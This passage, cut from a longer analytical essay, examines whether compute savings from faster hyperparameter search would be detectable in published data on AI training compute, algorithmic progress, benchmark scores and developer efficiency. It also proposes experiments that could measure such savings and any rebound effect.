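The 10% is probably too high for frontier developers, which already avoid the full-size searches that the 2.7-fold speed-up is measured against.

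A saving can be worth a lot of money and still not show up in published data. Under the same assumptions, OpenAI would have saved about $570 million of its estimated $5 billion of research compute in 2024, more than the estimated cost of all its final runs. But that saving is smaller than the uncertainty in the $5 billion estimate, which is about $1 billion. It would also lower one year's growth from 4.5× to 4.0×, which is still within Epoch AI's range for training compute.

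### Whether better settings would show up as algorithmic progress

If better search improves the final run instead, it should show up as algorithmic progress. The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started with results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text-prediction tests and fitted this formula:

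loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

effective parameters = N × e^(a × t)

effective data = D × e^(b × t)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the time in years since a reference date. The fit determines the constants. If a is positive, a newer model performs as if it had more parameters than it does. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b.

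The 2024 study found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means algorithms become about 2.7× as efficient each year.

Hyperparameters don't appear in the formula. A better learning rate, a new architecture and cleaner data can all lower the loss for the same N and D, so the fitted a and b combine the effects of all three. According to the study, its method can't reliably measure specific innovations or separate better data from better use of data.

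A sudden improvement in tuning would also be hard to spot. The researchers tested whether progress sped up or slowed down at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Only 2017 showed a pronounced difference, and the test was too weak to rule out smaller changes. The Apple team sped up its large run 1.32-fold by tuning components separately, a gain equal to about 3.4 months of average progress. The interval for one year of progress runs from 1.8× to 6.3×, which is too wide for a gain of that size to be detectable.

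### Separating tuning from architecture and data

Controlled experiments can separate the effects of innovations that a historical trend combines. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed or replaced components of small language models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Changing the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. Better optimisers and normalisation each gave less than a twofold gain.

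The gains also overlapped. The separate estimates multiply to a 21.7-fold efficiency gain for a modern Transformer over an LSTM, the older design it replaced, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold. A developer therefore can't calculate its total gain by multiplying a published gain from better tuning by the gains from its other improvements.

The 2024 study's trend implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000× over roughly a decade. The latest revision of Gundlach and colleagues' paper accounts for about 3,360× by 2023:

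| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute levels | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and training data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other innovations | 2.6× | 12% |

These figures involve a lot of extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extended the fitted lines to runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. There is also a gap of about 6.5-fold between their total and the trend. The researchers suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain it. Better tuning could be among those small innovations, but the experiments didn't measure its contribution.

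The 3.7-fold gain is the closest figure here to an estimate of the benefit of better search. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase parameters and training data in equal proportion. Developers choose both before training, so this was a hyperparameter result in a broad sense, and it came from running many small experiments.

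Bad settings in small runs can also affect large ones. Every run behind the 2020 recommendation had a warm-up period of the same length, during which the learning rate rose from a low value, and later researchers traced part of the recommendation's error to this. The 2024 study separately estimated that the new rule cut the compute needed for frontier models by a factor of two to four, which fits the 3.7-fold estimate. Both figures depend on the assumption that developers had followed the old rule, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that for many models nobody knows which rule they used.

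This gain came from knowing which settings to use, and developers could reuse the result. The gain wouldn't have required a more efficient algorithm for choosing trials, so it isn't evidence that Bayesian or multi-fidelity search has improved final runs.

Tuning also affects the measured value of other innovations. An experiment that compares two algorithms really compares each algorithm with the settings chosen for it:

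measured gain = true gain × (efficiency lost by the old algorithm's settings ÷ efficiency lost by the new algorithm's settings)

Here the losses are factors, so a value of 2 means that bad settings double the compute needed. Suppose a new optimiser is 1.5 times as efficient as the old one when both have ideal settings. If the old one's settings double its compute needs and the new one's are ideal, the measured gain is threefold.

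Researchers long thought that plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) was much worse than Adam for training Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found only a very small difference with the right hyperparameters, but when they tried to scale up a Transformer with SGD themselves, they nearly always failed at batch sizes above 128. They searched for good learning rates in the same way for each kind of model, though they acknowledge that better settings could still narrow the gaps they found.

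A larger final run can also make algorithms look better. If an innovation helps more at larger scales, its measured gain rises with compute even when nobody improves the algorithm. In one example from the paper, the efficiency of the same kind of model grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs and not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. A developer that put its search savings into a larger final run could therefore appear to have made algorithmic progress.

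### Comparing models and developers

Another approach is to check whether some models do better than their training compute would predict. This requires a common measure of performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope k:

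predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (C − D)))

Two models can then be compared even if they have never taken the same test. The 2025 paper's estimates of algorithmic progress are somewhat higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

Frontier capability grew by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If this came from compute growing 4.5× a year and algorithms improving 2.7× a year, a 1.32-fold gain from tuning would add about 0.06 units, less than half the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Two models could easily differ by that much for other reasons. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, which suggests that developers aim for different strengths.

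Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for differences between developers more directly. They fitted a regression to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025:

log(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The score is accuracy, adjusted for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The period effect covers progress that all developers share. Dividing any effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the resulting power expresses it as a multiple of compute.

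Shared progress raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold over the period. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as the baseline group of small developers. Even among models from the same developer, one at the 90th percentile for efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. By comparison, a 1.32-fold efficiency gain from tuning would raise a score of 50% by about 2.4 percentage points.

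Tuning contributes to these differences, but the regression can't isolate its effect. The developer effect includes data quality, fine-tuning methods and learning from other models. The remainder accounts for 47% of the variation across all the models and includes experimentation and tuning choices, specialisation and chance. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on a set of hard maths problems, the spread grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Much of the spread therefore probably reflects what each model was for, rather than how well its developer chose the learning rate.

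Errors in the compute figures also end up in the remainder. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 60 times Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimate. If Epoch AI is right, most of the model's apparent inefficiency comes from the error in its compute figure. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from the same speculative source, and the main patterns held. That supports their conclusions about scale, but it doesn't show that the remainder measures tuning.

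### When cheaper searches lead to more searches

The developer may also respond to cheaper searches by running more of them. Economists call this a rebound effect. Suppose the number of searches rises by about ε% whenever the compute per search falls by 1%. A speed-up of s then changes total search compute by a factor of s^(ε − 1). With the earlier assumptions and a final run that stays the same size:

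| ε | Number of searches | Search compute | Research compute | Final-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | −63% | −10% | 20.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.6× | −39% | −6% | 19.2% |
| 1 | 2.7× | unchanged | unchanged | 18.0% |
| 1.5 | 4.4× | +64% | +11% | 16.3% |

A more efficient search method could therefore raise or lower the final-run share. If the share fell, a forecaster couldn't tell whether search had become less efficient or so much more efficient that the developer used it far more often.

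Some evidence is consistent with rebound in final runs. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimates the energy used to train 234 models in Epoch AI's database. Energy use grew exponentially from 2013 to 2025, even though chips became much more efficient. Models trained on more efficient chips tended to use more energy in total.

But chips improved and budgets grew over the same period, so this correlation doesn't show that efficiency caused the larger runs. Without better chips, developers might have spent even more on energy or trained smaller models.

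The paper's evidence on software is weaker. Morand and colleagues measure efficiency by training compute per parameter, which they expect to fall if algorithms improve. But for an ordinary language model, compute per parameter is six times the number of training tokens. A developer that followed the Chinchilla rule and trained a smaller model on more data would therefore look less efficient, even though it needed less compute for the same performance. Morand and colleagues also leave out development runs, where any rebound from more efficient hyperparameter search would appear first.

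Olmo's experiment share rose sharply between the institute's two accounts. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to extra training stages. A strong rebound would also raise the share, but they don't report a change in search method that made trials cheaper, so there is no particular reason to prefer that explanation.

AI agents could produce a rebound even if each trial used as much compute as before, because they reduce the researcher time each trial takes. Morrison and colleagues suggest that automated research could raise the cost of experiments, but they have no data on this yet. Agents in Li's study of collision detection ran about 390 experiments a day, and the team behind LISA ran about 28 jobs a day in the 2010s, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. Li doesn't report how many experiments people would have run on the same task. Most of the agents' experiments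 also came before the last bug fix, so a large increase in trials can include many of little use.

If the developer instead puts the whole 10% saving into the final run, that run grows by 57%, from 18 to about 28 units out of every 100. That is equal to 3.6 months of growth at 4.5× a year. Of the possible effects of search savings, this would be the easiest to see if the training compute of recent closed models were public.

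### Data that would identify an effect

More data of the kind already available might not help much. Of the 62 systems in Costa's audit, 43 have an estimate of training compute and 26 have a METR time horizon, but only seven have both. Costa points out that a line through those seven can't separate the effects of compute, algorithms, data and the way METR ran the test. Hyperparameter search is another possible cause, and it makes the problem harder because no database records which search method a developer used.

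To measure a search method's effect, researchers would need logs from before and after a developer adopted it, with each run matched to its search. The model size, data, architecture and required score would also have to stay the same. Otherwise, the later search could use less compute because the problem was easier or the developer accepted worse settings.

It is difficult to keep everything fixed inside a company that changes its models every few months, but a second team that keeps the old method would provide a comparison. Suppose one team's searches fall from 10,000 to 6,000 GPU-hours after it switches, while the other team's rise from 10,000 to 15,000 because both are now tuning larger models. Comparing the first team's searches before and after the switch suggests a 40% saving. Compared with the second team's, they use 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold speed-up. This comparison is valid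 only if the two teams' compute use would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

It would be more reliable for the developer to choose the old or new method at random each time it starts a small search. If the compute needed typically varies by a factor of two between searches, about 8 searches with each method would give an 80% chance of detecting a 2.7-fold speed-up at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 1.3-fold speed-up would take about 110 searches with each. LISA's developers ran 123 grid searches on a single project, so search counts like these are realistic for small models.

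To detect a rebound, the developer would also have to record total search compute over the following months. If compute per search fell by 63% but the total fell by only 20%, the team would be running about 2.2 times as many searches. Random assignment within a team can't show whether the new method caused that increase, because the compute saved on some searches becomes available to the whole team. Testing this would require some teams to switch while others waited, with every team free to decide how many searches to run.
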